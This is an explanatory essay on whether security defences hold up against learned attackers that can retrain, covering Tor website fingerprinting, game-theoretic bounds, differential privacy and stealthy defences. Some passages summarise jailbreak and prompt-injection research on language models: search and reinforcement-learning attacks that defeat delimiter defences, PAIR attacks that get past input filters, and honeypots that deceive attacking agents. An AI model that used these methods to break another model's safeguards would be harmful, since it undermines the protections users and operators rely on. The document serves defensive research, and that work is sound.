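# Defences against learned attackers, and whether they must assume the attacker cannot retrain

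## What is a learned attacker, and what is retraining?

Website fingerprinting is a technique for working out which website a person is visiting from their encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. Its usual target is Tor, a volunteer-run network that sends each connection through three relays so that no single relay can link the user to the destination. Tor splits the data into 512-byte cells and wraps them in several layers of encryption. An eavesdropper between the user and the first relay, such as an internet provider, therefore can't see the content or the destination, but can record the time and direction of each packet. Web pages differ in size and in the order their parts load, so they produce different packet patterns, which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can learn to tell apart. The neural network in *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) reached 98.3% accuracy on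 undisguised traffic.

A defence can disguise the pattern by adding dummy packets, holding real ones back, or splitting the traffic over several routes. The classifier learned from undisguised traffic, so its accuracy falls. But the eavesdropper can turn on the same defence, visit the websites of interest, record the disguised traffic and train the classifier again on the recordings. *TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reports that this retraining is enough to undo many of the defences that use little extra bandwidth and add little delay.

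*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of this exchange on a related problem, in which the eavesdropper tries to identify the type of internet-connected device sending the traffic. It scored the attacks by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every device type equal weight. On one dataset, five attack models averaged 0.917 on undisguised traffic. The average fell to 0.796 once the defence was on, and rose to 0.925 when the researchers retrained the models with disguised traffic included.

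The eavesdropper in these examples is a *learned attacker*: an attacker whose behaviour comes from a trained model, as opposed to rules that a person wrote down. A *frozen attacker* is a learned attacker whose training ended before the defence existed and who has not updated the model since. A *retrained attacker* has trained on data from the defended system, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing model on new examples. The share of the lost success that the attacker regains this way is the *recovery*:

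recovery = (retrained score − frozen score) / (undefended score − frozen score)

For the figures above, that is 0.129 / 0.121, or slightly more than 100%. The retrained models were trained on more traffic than the frozen ones, which may explain the excess. On another dataset in the same study, recovery was only 50%.

Learned attackers come in four main forms. A classifier like the eavesdropper's infers a secret from signals that a system leaks as a side effect. A model trained on scraped data uses that data in a way its subjects never agreed to. For example, a face recogniser may be built from photographs that people posted online, and the people in the photographs are then the defenders. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) learns to beat a particular opponent, the *victim*, in a game or other shared environment. An attacking language model writes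 text meant to make another language model break its rules or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in its input.

This reverses the usual roles in adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned models hold up against people who want them to fail. In the spam example from *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), the defender owns the model, a spam filter, and the spammer misspells words to get past it. Retraining the filter is one of the defender's countermeasures. When the attacker owns the model, the defender alters the model's input to make it fail, and the attacker can respond by retraining it.

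### Three meanings of "adaptive"

An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. A *static evaluation* instead tests the defence against a fixed set of attacks or a frozen attacker. Retraining is one way to make an attack adaptive, but researchers use the same word for two other activities, and a defence that survives one of them may fail against the others.

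*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used all of them against 12 defences for language models. One attack searched for a better input. A language model proposed variations on candidate attack texts, each variation was scored using the defended system's responses, and the best went on to the next round. The attacking model's weights, the numbers set during training, did not change. Another attack used retraining. A language model again proposed texts and received scores, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm used the scores to change its weights. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people worked out attacks by hand.

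Redesign by hand can change the whole method as well as the individual attack. In website fingerprinting, the RF attack replaced the exact sequence of packets with counts of packets in fixed time slots. *SCSM* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such counts hold up better under a defence because they depend less on the exact arrangement of packets. Extra training on the old input format would never have produced that change. A person had to think of it, and the new classifier then still needed training.

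The distinction matters because a frozen model can still be dangerous. On one benchmark, Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that marks trusted text with special delimiters. Static attacks had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) as low as 1%. Search raised the rate above 95% without changing the attacking model's weights. A passive eavesdropper, by contrast, only listens, so it has no input to search for and must either retrain or redesign.

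Search needs queries to the defended system and some signal of how close each attempt came, but no labelled dataset or training run. It can take many queries. GCG, a standard search method for language models, uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a passage of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Retraining needs data from the defended system, together with labels or a reward. The eavesdropper gets labels by visiting known websites, so each label takes almost no effort. Keeping the data current takes more work, because attackers must keep collecting and labelling traffic as websites and networks change, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A model that learns from rewards must instead make repeated attempts on the defended system, which the defender may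 notice.

Training an attacker can require little labelled data. Deng and colleagues first trained a model on unlabelled, undefended traffic, then fine-tuned it on ten labelled recordings of defended traffic for each of 95 websites, using four consumer graphics cards. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 against a defence that fills gaps with dummy packets, but only 0.07 against Tamaraw, which forces traffic into a regular schedule and adds more overhead. Training can also require only modest computing power. The network in *Local Order Matters* (2026) has about 95,000 parameters and trains on an ordinary processor. It identifies the correct website from a fixed list 54.2% of the time on traffic under FRONT, a defence that injects dummy packets at random times.

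Redesign takes human skill and time, which are harder to quantify. Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but add that testing with many people is expensive and that some are better at it than others.

An eavesdropper may also have to retrain for reasons unrelated to the defence, because websites change and a classifier becomes less accurate. Deng and colleagues adapted their model once to real Tor traffic and did not update it again. The correct site was among its top three guesses 80.3% of the time in the first week and 67.7% five weeks later. Liang and colleagues design their defence on the assumption that eavesdroppers must retrain periodically, and insert packets in a pattern chosen to mislead any model that trains on it. This assumption is reasonable for websites but weaker for signals that change more slowly, such as faces.

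### Threat models and levels of access

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so a claim of security means little without a *threat model*, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data *D*, the features *X* that the target model takes as input, the learning algorithm *f*, and the trained parameters *w*.

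- A *white-box* attacker knows all of (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*). Testers use this case to find the worst that could happen.
- A *grey-box* attacker typically knows *X* and *f* but has neither *D* nor *w*. Such an attacker can collect similar data and train a substitute model, then work out the attack on the substitute.
- A *black-box* attacker can only send queries and look at the answers.

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final output.

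These definitions concern knowledge of a learned model, but they carry over fairly well to an eavesdropper's knowledge of a defence. White-box access would mean knowing the code, the settings and the random numbers behind each dummy packet. Grey-box access would mean knowing the code without some of the settings, and black-box access would mean having only recordings of disguised traffic. Most of the traffic research here assumes grey-box access. Deng and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper knows the defence mechanism and can collect a limited number of labelled recordings made under it. In *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), the eavesdropper has the source code but lacks a secret that the user's side holds at run time. The defender in that paper knows nothing about the eavesdropper's classifier.

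Access and retraining are separate matters. An eavesdropper who can use the defended network and record the result can retrain without reading its code, and one who has read all the code may still be using an outdated classifier. A threat model for a learned attacker must therefore also specify whether the attacker may train on defended data, how much of it, and how often.

Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes the attacker. They accept that some real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't think a defence belongs in that class if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for a defence that claims to be secure, though a defender who only wants to make mass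 surveillance more expensive might accept a lower one.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a cipher system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La Cryptographie Militaire*. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the tables, code books and machines, which too many people handle and any engagement might expose. He exempted the key, a small piece of information that the correspondents can remember without notes and change whenever they like.

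Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs thought it essential to be able to change keys, but warned armies against counting on doing so in the middle of a long campaign.

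Kerckhoffs also answered an argument like one often made for weak disguises. Some authorities of his day held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in wartime soon lose their importance. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages matter for longer than a day, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Besides, once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. A retrained classifier gives an eavesdropper much the same advantage. After training it once, the eavesdropper can read all later traffic under the unchanged defence until the websites change.

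What counts as a key is less obvious here than in cryptography. The run-time secret in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* is one candidate. Random choice alone may not be enough, because a new key must make knowledge of the old one useless. Worae and colleagues tested their retrained attackers on traffic for which the same defence had made fresh random choices. The attackers' scores hardly changed, presumably because the models had learned what all the random versions had in common.

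If a defence's design is public, anyone can run it on their own traffic and produce as much training data as they want. Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes a public design, therefore nearly implies that the attacker *can* retrain, though cost, delay, missing labels or lack of interest might mean that the attacker *does not*. Yet Cui and colleagues report that researchers test most website-fingerprinting defences only against models trained before deployment. It is unclear what a good result against such a frozen attacker shows, since accuracy can fall either because the identifying pattern has gone or because the model has never seen its new form. It is also unclear whether a defence may ever rely on the attacker staying frozen.

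## When does a defence still work after the attacker retrains?

Write L(d, a) for the success of attack a against defence d, measured for example as an attack success rate or a classifier's accuracy. A static evaluation with a frozen attacker measures L(d, a₀), where a₀ is the attack as it stood before d existed. An attacker who can retrain might end up with any attack that training can produce, so a claim about such an attacker concerns the largest value over all of them:

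max over a of L(d, a)

The attack that reaches this maximum is the *best response* to d. Since a₀ is one of the available attacks, L(d, a₀) can't exceed the maximum, and the difference between them is the most the attacker could gain by retraining.

A retrained attacker may fall short of the best response because it has too little data or a poorly chosen model, so its score is only a lower bound on the maximum. An experiment with retraining can show that a defence fails, but it can't show that the defence would hold against an attacker with more data. A claim about the maximum needs an argument that covers every attack in a stated set. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) make such an argument for model stealing, in which an attacker buys answers from a company's model and trains a copy on them, while the company perturbs the answers to make the copy worse. They score a defence by the copy's error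 when the attacker uses the best combination of queries and learning algorithm from a stated collection. They compare defences only at an equal loss of quality for honest customers, because a service could achieve perfect privacy by returning pure noise, but its answers would be useless.

### The order of moves

A defender who releases a defence and lets attackers study it is the leader in a *Stackelberg game*. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds, as when one firm chooses how much to produce before another does. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it before moving. A released defence fits this description fairly well. The defender's best choice is the defence d that minimises max over a of L(d, a), the defender's loss under the most damaging attack a.

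A designer who tunes a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks has reversed the order. Now the attacker has committed and the defender responds, so the attacker can get at most max over a of min over d of L(d, a). The *minimax inequality* relates the two:

max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a)

Each side does at least as well moving second as moving first. For any defence d′ and attack a′, min over d of L(d, a′) ≤ L(d′, a′) ≤ max over a of L(d′, a). This holds for every pair, so it holds when a′ maximises the left side and d′ minimises the right side. The left side is then the defender's loss when the defender moves second, and the right side is the loss when the defender moves first. A result obtained with the defender moving second can therefore overstate how well the defence works.

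The two values are equal when the game has a *saddle point*, a pair (d\*, a\*) such that, for every a and d,

L(d\*, a) ≤ L(d\*, a\*) ≤ L(d, a\*)

An attacker using a\* against d\* gains nothing by retraining, and the defender gains nothing by redesigning. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player *zero-sum* game (one where each side's gain is exactly the other's loss) with finitely many moves has a saddle point if both sides may randomise. Conitzer points out that in such games, the best random mix to commit to publicly is the same as the best mix when both sides choose at once. A defender who may randomise therefore loses nothing by going first.

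### A monitoring game

Suppose an intruder can enter a building by route A or route B, and the defender has one guard. A guard on A catches 90% of the intruders who use it, and a guard on B catches 60%. An unguarded route always succeeds. The intruder's success rates are then:

| | Intruder uses A | Intruder uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on A | 10% | 100% |
| Guard on B | 100% | 40% |

The intruder's policy learned to use route B before there was any guard. If that policy is frozen, the defender should guard B, which cuts the intruder's success from 100% to 40%. But an intruder that retrains will learn to use A and succeed every time, recovering all the success it lost. If the defender moves the guard permanently to A, the intruder's best response is B, so no fixed post can hold a retrained intruder below 100%. If the intruder had to choose a route before the defender placed the guard, its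 best choice would be B, with 40% success. The two sides of the minimax inequality are therefore 0.4 and 1.

Randomising closes the gap. Let the defender guard A with probability p each day, and B otherwise. The intruder's success is

- by route A: 0.1p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p
- by route B: 1p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p

A higher p makes A safer and B more dangerous, so the defender does best where the two are equal:

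1 − 0.9p = 0.4 + 0.6p, which gives 0.6 = 1.5p and p = 0.4

Both routes then succeed 1 − 0.36 = 64% of the time, and so does any mixture of them, so the intruder cannot do better by retraining. At the saddle point, the intruder uses route A 40% of the time, and succeeds 64% of the time wherever the guard stands.

With this protection, however, the frozen attacker also succeeds 64% of the time, up from 40% when the guard is always on B. If the defender assigns probability q to the attacker having retrained, the attacker's expected success rate against a permanent guard on B is 0.4(1 − q) + q = 0.4 + 0.6q. This is below 64% only when q is below 0.4.

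Whether the mix works also depends on what the attacker can see. An intruder may learn that the guard is on route A 40% of the time, but one who can see where the guard is today will take the other route and always succeed. Conitzer likewise distinguishes committing to a random mix from choosing a fixed strategy at random and then letting the follower see the choice.

For a game with a short list of moves, a linear program quickly finds the defender's best mix. It chooses the probabilities that minimise v, subject to the condition that no attack on the list succeeds more often than v. Such a list is rarely available for learned attackers. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who tampers with a victim agent's observations, actions or rewards. Once the victim's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning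 problem, and the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy. Finding the best defence can be much harder. If the attacker can alter the victim's observations, the problem is NP-hard in general, even to approximate, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Real attackers pay for their training, so their gain is not exactly the defender's loss, and the maximum loss calculated for a zero-sum game may be too pessimistic. When a game is not zero-sum, committing publicly to a strategy can even be an advantage. In an example from Conitzer, one player gets 1 when both players choose at once, 2 by committing first to a fixed move, and up to 2.5 by committing first to a random mix of moves.

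### How much a classifier can learn

An eavesdropper has no route to choose, only a rule for turning observations into guesses. For this kind of attacker the maximum has an exact formula. Suppose a user visits one of two equally likely websites, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that each site produces the traffic x once the defence is on. The best possible rule guesses whichever site makes x more likely, so its accuracy is

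½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible x. Since max(P, Q) = (P + Q + |P − Q|)/2, and P and Q each sum to 1, this equals

(1 + TV)/2, where TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) prove a version for any number of secrets, in which the two most distinguishable secrets set the limit. The formula doesn't depend on the attacker's model, training data or computing power, so it covers every retrained classifier.

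To see what it implies, suppose site A always sends 100 packets and site B always sends 200. A classifier trained on this traffic has learned to guess B whenever it counts more than 150. The defender considers three defences that add dummy packets:

| Defence | A sends | B sends | Frozen classifier | Best retrained classifier | Average dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
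| Add 100 to both | 200 | 300 | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| Pad both to 300 | 300 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| Add 0 or 100 at random | 100 or 200 | 200 or 300 | 75% | 75% | 50 |

Adding 100 dummy packets to each site's traffic puts it all above the old threshold, so the frozen classifier always outputs B and is right half the time. The distributions still don't overlap, so TV remains 1, and a retrained classifier moves its threshold to 250 and is right every time. Padding both sites to 300 packets makes TV zero and limits any classifier to 50% accuracy. Padding both to 200 would do the same with a third as many dummy packets. With random padding, each site sends 200 packets half the time, so TV is ½ and the limit is 75%. The old threshold already achieves this, so retraining doesn't improve accuracy.

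A static evaluation would score the first two defences equally, at 50%, and put random padding last. Against a retrained classifier, adding 100 to both provides no protection and is the worst of the three. Retraining can recover any accuracy that the frozen classifier loses below (1 + TV)/2. It is therefore harmless only where the defence removes information, because a new classifier can learn information that has merely been moved.

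### Removing information

Real websites differ in much more than their packet counts, and no one knows their true distributions. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) estimated the limit from recordings of 100 web pages, each loaded 90 times over Tor. The method uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new recording the label of the most similar one in the training set. With unlimited data, such a classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible one, so its error rate yields a lower bound on any other classifier's.

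The estimated minimum error was 6.2% without a defence and 69.0% under Tamaraw, the regular-schedule defence. Blind guessing would be wrong 99% of the time, so even under Tamaraw a classifier could still be right on up to 31% of visits. Tamaraw increased the number of packets by 258% and the time taken by 341%. WTF-PAD, which adds dummy packets without delaying real ones, had a minimum error of 48.6% and increased the number of packets by 247%.

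These bounds cover every learning algorithm, but only for a given set of features (the measurements the classifier takes as input). An attacker who redesigns the input, as the RF attack did with its packet counts per time slot, can achieve a lower error than the bounds allow. A bound computed on the raw packet sequences would cover every choice of features, because no transformation of the data can lower the best possible error. But Cherubin found that estimates of this bound converge too slowly to be of much use.

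Decoys are another way to remove information. In a honeyword system, a server stores each user's real password in a shuffled list with n − 1 fake ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to try. Earlier researchers tested these systems with attacks built from collections of real passwords. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, instead assume that the thief knows exactly how people choose passwords and how the server generates fakes. They prove that the thief's first guess is right with probability at most M/n. To find M, divide the chance that a person picks a given password by the chance that the server generates it, and take the largest result over all passwords. With 20 entries and M = 2, the limit is 10%. The bound assumes that the server could generate any password a person might pick, because a thief who saw one that it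 could never generate would know it was real.

Partial overlap protects less each time the attacker observes the same secret. Under random padding, a count of 100 reveals site A and a count of 300 reveals site B, so an eavesdropper who knows that several visits were to the same site stays in doubt only if every count was 200. The eavesdropper's best accuracy rises from 75% after one visit to 87.5% after two and 98.4% after five. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the general rule that if one observation leaves a security of β, defined as 1 − TV for the most distinguishable pair of secrets, then k independent observations leave at least β to the power k. Random padding (β = ½) leaves exactly this minimum, while padding to 300 (β = 1) never weakens. Wang and colleagues describe a similar loss in model stealing, where the attacker can use more queries to average away noise that the company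 adds independently to each answer. The attacker's copy improves much more slowly if the noise is correlated across many answers.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the output of a randomised procedure, such as the training of a model. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

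Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an attacker looks at the output and guesses whether a person's record was in the data, and let S be the outputs that lead to a guess of "yes". If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, the definition becomes a limit on true positives in terms of false positives:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

It also gives 1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ when applied to the "no" guesses. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a procedure is differentially private exactly when both limits hold for every decision rule, which includes any retrained classifier.

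The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most 7.4% of the people who were in the data. If a person is equally likely to be in the data or not, the attacker's accuracy can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), a limit that Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show to be tight. This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee offers almost no protection. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Adding up the ε of 30 procedures with ε = 0.1 each gives ε = 3, which would allow 95% accuracy. The exact formula that Kairouz and colleagues derived lowers that limit to about 61%.

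Training with a useful ε makes models noticeably worse. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a one-billion-parameter language model with ε ≤ 2 and could detect no memorised training text in its output. The model scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. Overall, it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Raising ε may not help much. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning with ε = 3 lowered one model's accuracy at sorting news articles from 90.1% to 75.3%. With ε = 8, its accuracy was 77.1%.

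The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and for a secret that appears in seven sequences, the guarantee weakens to about ε = 14. Whoever trains the model also has to add the noise, so people whose photographs a stranger has scraped cannot use differential privacy to protect themselves.

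### Certified robustness and restricted reach

When the defender owns the model and the attacker alters its input, the defender can look for a *certificate*, a proof that no permitted alteration of a given input changes the model's answer. The permitted alterations are usually those that keep the input within some distance r of the original. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) defines the *adversarial risk* as the average, over a population of inputs, of the largest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. A proven upper bound on this risk holds whether the attacker finds the alteration by search, by retraining or by hand.

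They give a small example with points on a line. Negative examples lie at 0, positive ones lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only on the far left and another only on the far right. Each is wrong on a quarter of the unaltered points, but an attacker can make either one wrong on all of them. If the defender picks between the two by a coin flip that the attacker can't foresee, as in the guard's mixed strategy, the error falls to three quarters, because moving a negative point to one side fools only one of the classifiers. That is still worse than always answering "positive", which is wrong only half the time. No defence can do better than that here, because the attacker can move every positive point to 0, where the negative ones are, which reduces the total variation distance between the classes to zero.

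A larger permitted set broadens the guarantee but lets the attacker erase more of the difference between the classes. There is no guarantee outside the set. This is awkward for text because no simple distance separates harmless changes from attacks. Changing one word can reverse the meaning, while rewriting a whole page may preserve it.

A defender can also limit what an attack can reach. McMahan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corner regions. The usual best path earns 3 points, but it runs through one of those regions, and the best attacks reduce the score to 0, −100 or −160, depending on what the attacker can tamper with. The optimal defence is a path that passes between the two regions and earns 3 points whatever the attacker has learned.

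In that grid the safe path was as short as the unsafe one, so the defence didn't lengthen the route. Usually the defender gives up some function. An email assistant that can't send messages can't be tricked into sending one, but it also can't send the ones its user wants. The guarantee also depends on the defender knowing where the attacker can interfere, and a third unmonitored region on the path would void it.

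### Cryptographic hardness

Computational hardness is an exception to the rule that a defence must remove information, since information that nobody can feasibly extract is just as safe from retraining. Encryption usually leaves the information in place. Anyone with unlimited computing power could read a long message encrypted with a short key by trying every key, so the guarantee covers only feasible attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions of security typically cover all attackers within a computational limit, such as all that run in polynomial time. That includes any classifier trained within the limit, so a network that could tell encrypted messages apart would count as a break of the cipher. Eavesdroppers on Tor therefore train on the timing and direction of packets, not the encrypted contents.

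The guarantee assumes that the key stays secret and that the underlying mathematical problem is hard, which cryptographers mostly have not proved. It also requires the recipient to hold the key, and friends looking at a photograph online have no key. A network also has to carry every dummy packet, whether or not the receiver can recognise it.

An attack that takes days on graphics processors (GPUs) is feasible, unlike a search through every 128-bit key. That search requires about 3.4 × 10³⁸ guesses, which would take a million processors, each testing a trillion keys a second, some ten trillion years. Each extra bit of key doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender. If 24 hours of training on a GPU cluster can break a defence, the defender has no comparable way to make the attack harder. The attacker can buy more processors or wait for cheaper ones, and needs to pay for the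 training only once.

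## What makes a defence stealthy, and how long can it stay hidden?

A defence is *stealthy* if the attacker cannot infer its presence or workings from what the attacker observes. Machine learning researchers mostly use "stealthy" to describe attacks, such as images altered in ways that people are not supposed to notice, and rarely test whether the attacks are stealthy. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 20 such attacks, scored the images with 24 measures of similarity and quality, and collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses from people who looked at them. People could see the changes made by most of the attacks, and the scores only roughly matched what people noticed.

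Power-grid security is one field that defines stealth for the defender. A grid operator estimates the state of the network from meter readings, and an attacker who knows the network's electrical properties can falsify the readings consistently enough to pass the operator's checks. In a *moving target defence*, the operator changes those properties so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) judges these defences by how well they detect attacks, what they cost, and their "hiddenness", meaning how well the operator hides from the attacker that the defence is on.

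### Four kinds of stealth

A defence can be stealthy in at least four ways, which have different consequences for retraining.

A defence is stealthy in the strictest sense if the attacker's observations have the same distribution with it as without it. *Maude-HCS* (2026) defines undetectability this way for messages hidden in network traffic. It compares an ordinary world with one in which the same protocol also carries hidden messages, and calls the messages undetectable if no adversary can reliably tell which world produced its observations. When the distributions match exactly, retraining can't help the attacker, because the new training data has the same distribution as the old.

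Whether a defence stays hidden also depends on whether the attacker has labelled traffic. In the earlier example of two equally likely websites, A sends 100 packets and B sends 200. If the defender pads A's traffic to 200 packets and sends half of B's over a second route, each site looks like the other. The overall mix of traffic is unchanged, so an eavesdropper that only listens notices nothing, even though its frozen classifier now gets every visit wrong. An eavesdropper that visits each site once through the defence will see the swap, and retraining will restore its accuracy to 100%. If the labelled traffic also looked the same as before, the eavesdropper would have nothing to notice, but its old classifier would work as well as ever. Complete indistinguishability is therefore useful only when the defence takes effect where the attacker can't see it, as a silent alarm does.

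Alternatively, the attacker may know that a defence exists and how it works, but not its current setting. Kerckhoffs's key and the guard's randomly chosen post are examples. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Cut-The-Rope, a game in which a defender makes random spot checks on a network while an intruder moves through it. As with the guard, if the defender uses the right probabilities and makes a fresh random choice each time, retraining cannot raise the intruder's success above a certain limit. If the setting never changes, the attacker can learn it from experience.

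A defence can also be stealthy because it has a small footprint, such as low overhead or a change to a photograph that viewers don't notice. This matters a great deal to its users, but it doesn't show whether the defence would withstand an attacker who retrains, because a model can learn to exploit or ignore a pattern too faint for people to see.

Finally, the defender may plant false information that the attacker believes. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating language models, one of which is told to give a suspected attacker vague, technical-sounding answers, so that the attacker thinks it is about to get past the safety rules. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) uses decoy systems (honeypots) to divert attacking language-model agents from the real target and give them fake secrets. It measures the deception by whether the agent reports a fake secret as real. An attacker that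 retrained on such results would reward itself for failures, which would reinforce the mistake. To correct the mistake, the attacker needs an independent way to check what it got.

Honest feedback, by contrast, can help the attacker. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) examines PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each response. All the PAIR attacks that got past an input filter did so by the fifth step, which the paper attributes to the filter's accurate refusals. This result does not measure how many of those attacks would have failed without the refusals.

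### What is it worth to hide a defence?

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, extended Cut-The-Rope to compare intruders that know different amounts about the defence. The intruder moves through an *attack graph*, whose nodes are vulnerabilities or compromised machines and whose arrows are the exploits that lead from one to the next. The arrows never form a loop, and every path leads to a valuable target. The intruder is already inside, but the defender doesn't know where, so it treats every node except the targets as an equally likely location. The defender places a limited number of sensors, each of which always catches an intruder that passes through its node.

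The defender returns at random times, and the intruder moves only in between. If the intruder makes λ moves per unit of time on average and the defender returns at an average rate of λ_D, the intruder's chance of making at least n moves before the defender returns is

(λ / (λ + λ_D))ⁿ

In the experiments, λ was 2 and λ_D was 1, so each step multiplied the chance of success by two thirds. An unguarded two-step path succeeded 44.4% of the time, and an unguarded five-step path succeeded 13.2% of the time.

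The intruder's choices form a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. The state is the intruder's current node and the number of steps taken, and an action is a choice of exploit. Only reaching a target earns a reward, which is 1, so the value of a policy is its probability of success. A node with a sensor leads to a "caught" state that ends the attempt. An intruder that knows where the sensors are should therefore take the shortest path that avoids them.

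Kouam and Rass considered three regimes:

- In the *Stackelberg* regime, the intruder sees the exact placement and makes its best response. The defender chooses the placement that minimises the success of that response.
- In the *belief-based* regime, the intruder acts on a belief about how likely each node is to have a sensor. The defender has influenced this belief by leaking misleading information, and knows the probability distribution it comes from (a Dirichlet distribution) but not the belief itself. It chooses the placement with the lowest average success over many sampled beliefs.
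- In the *blind* regime, the intruder assumes that every node is equally likely to have a sensor, and plans its route accordingly. The defender then chooses the best placement against that route.

The blind intruder is in effect a frozen attacker. It takes a shortest path because every node looks equally risky to it, and the defender moves second.

Hiding the sensors did not help the defender on the first network, the attack graph of a mobile warehouse robot called MiR100. The graph has 16 nodes and 24 arrows, and most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. All three regimes led to the same sensor placements and intruder success rates, down to 2.5% with five sensors. Choosing good locations mattered much more, since a defender that simply guarded the shortest paths left the intruder with a 16.7% chance of success.

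Information did matter on Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable test network that resembles a social media site. Its graph has 33 nodes, 57 arrows and four largely independent lines of attack, with no bottleneck common to all four. The best placement and the intruder's success differed between regimes because the intruder's route depended on what it believed. Optimised placements reduced its success from about 37.5% with one sensor to 9% with five, compared with 27.5% for guarding the shortest paths. This threefold advantage came from good placement rather than secrecy. Kouam and Rass also found, on Unguard and on the small graph of a robotic arm called MARA, that a placement designed for a fully informed intruder can do worse than necessary against one acting on planted beliefs.

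A small example in the same paper shows the value of secrecy. An intruder can reach the target through node B or node C with an 80% chance of success, or by a longer route through D and E with a 35% chance, and the defender has one sensor. If the intruder can see the sensor, it takes whichever short route is free and succeeds 80% of the time. If it instead relies on leaked information that makes it slightly more wary of B, it goes through C, and a defender who foresees this can put the sensor there and always catch it. (Kouam and Rass send the intruder through B in this case, which contradicts their formula, but swapping the labels B and C fixes the example.) They give the intruder's average success rate against the belief-based defender as 60%, which corresponds to running into the sensor a quarter of the time.

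The defender can get much of this gain without deceiving anyone. Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, because security teams often find random ones difficult to carry out. If the defender instead flipped a coin to choose between B and C and hid only the result, each short route would succeed 40% of the time and the long one 35%. Retraining could not raise the intruder's success above 40%. Planting a false belief might reduce it to zero, but an intruder that saw through the deception would be back at 80%. A fixed placement is also hard to hide from an intruder that keeps returning, because each capture reveals where a sensor is. The blind regime leaves out this kind of learning.

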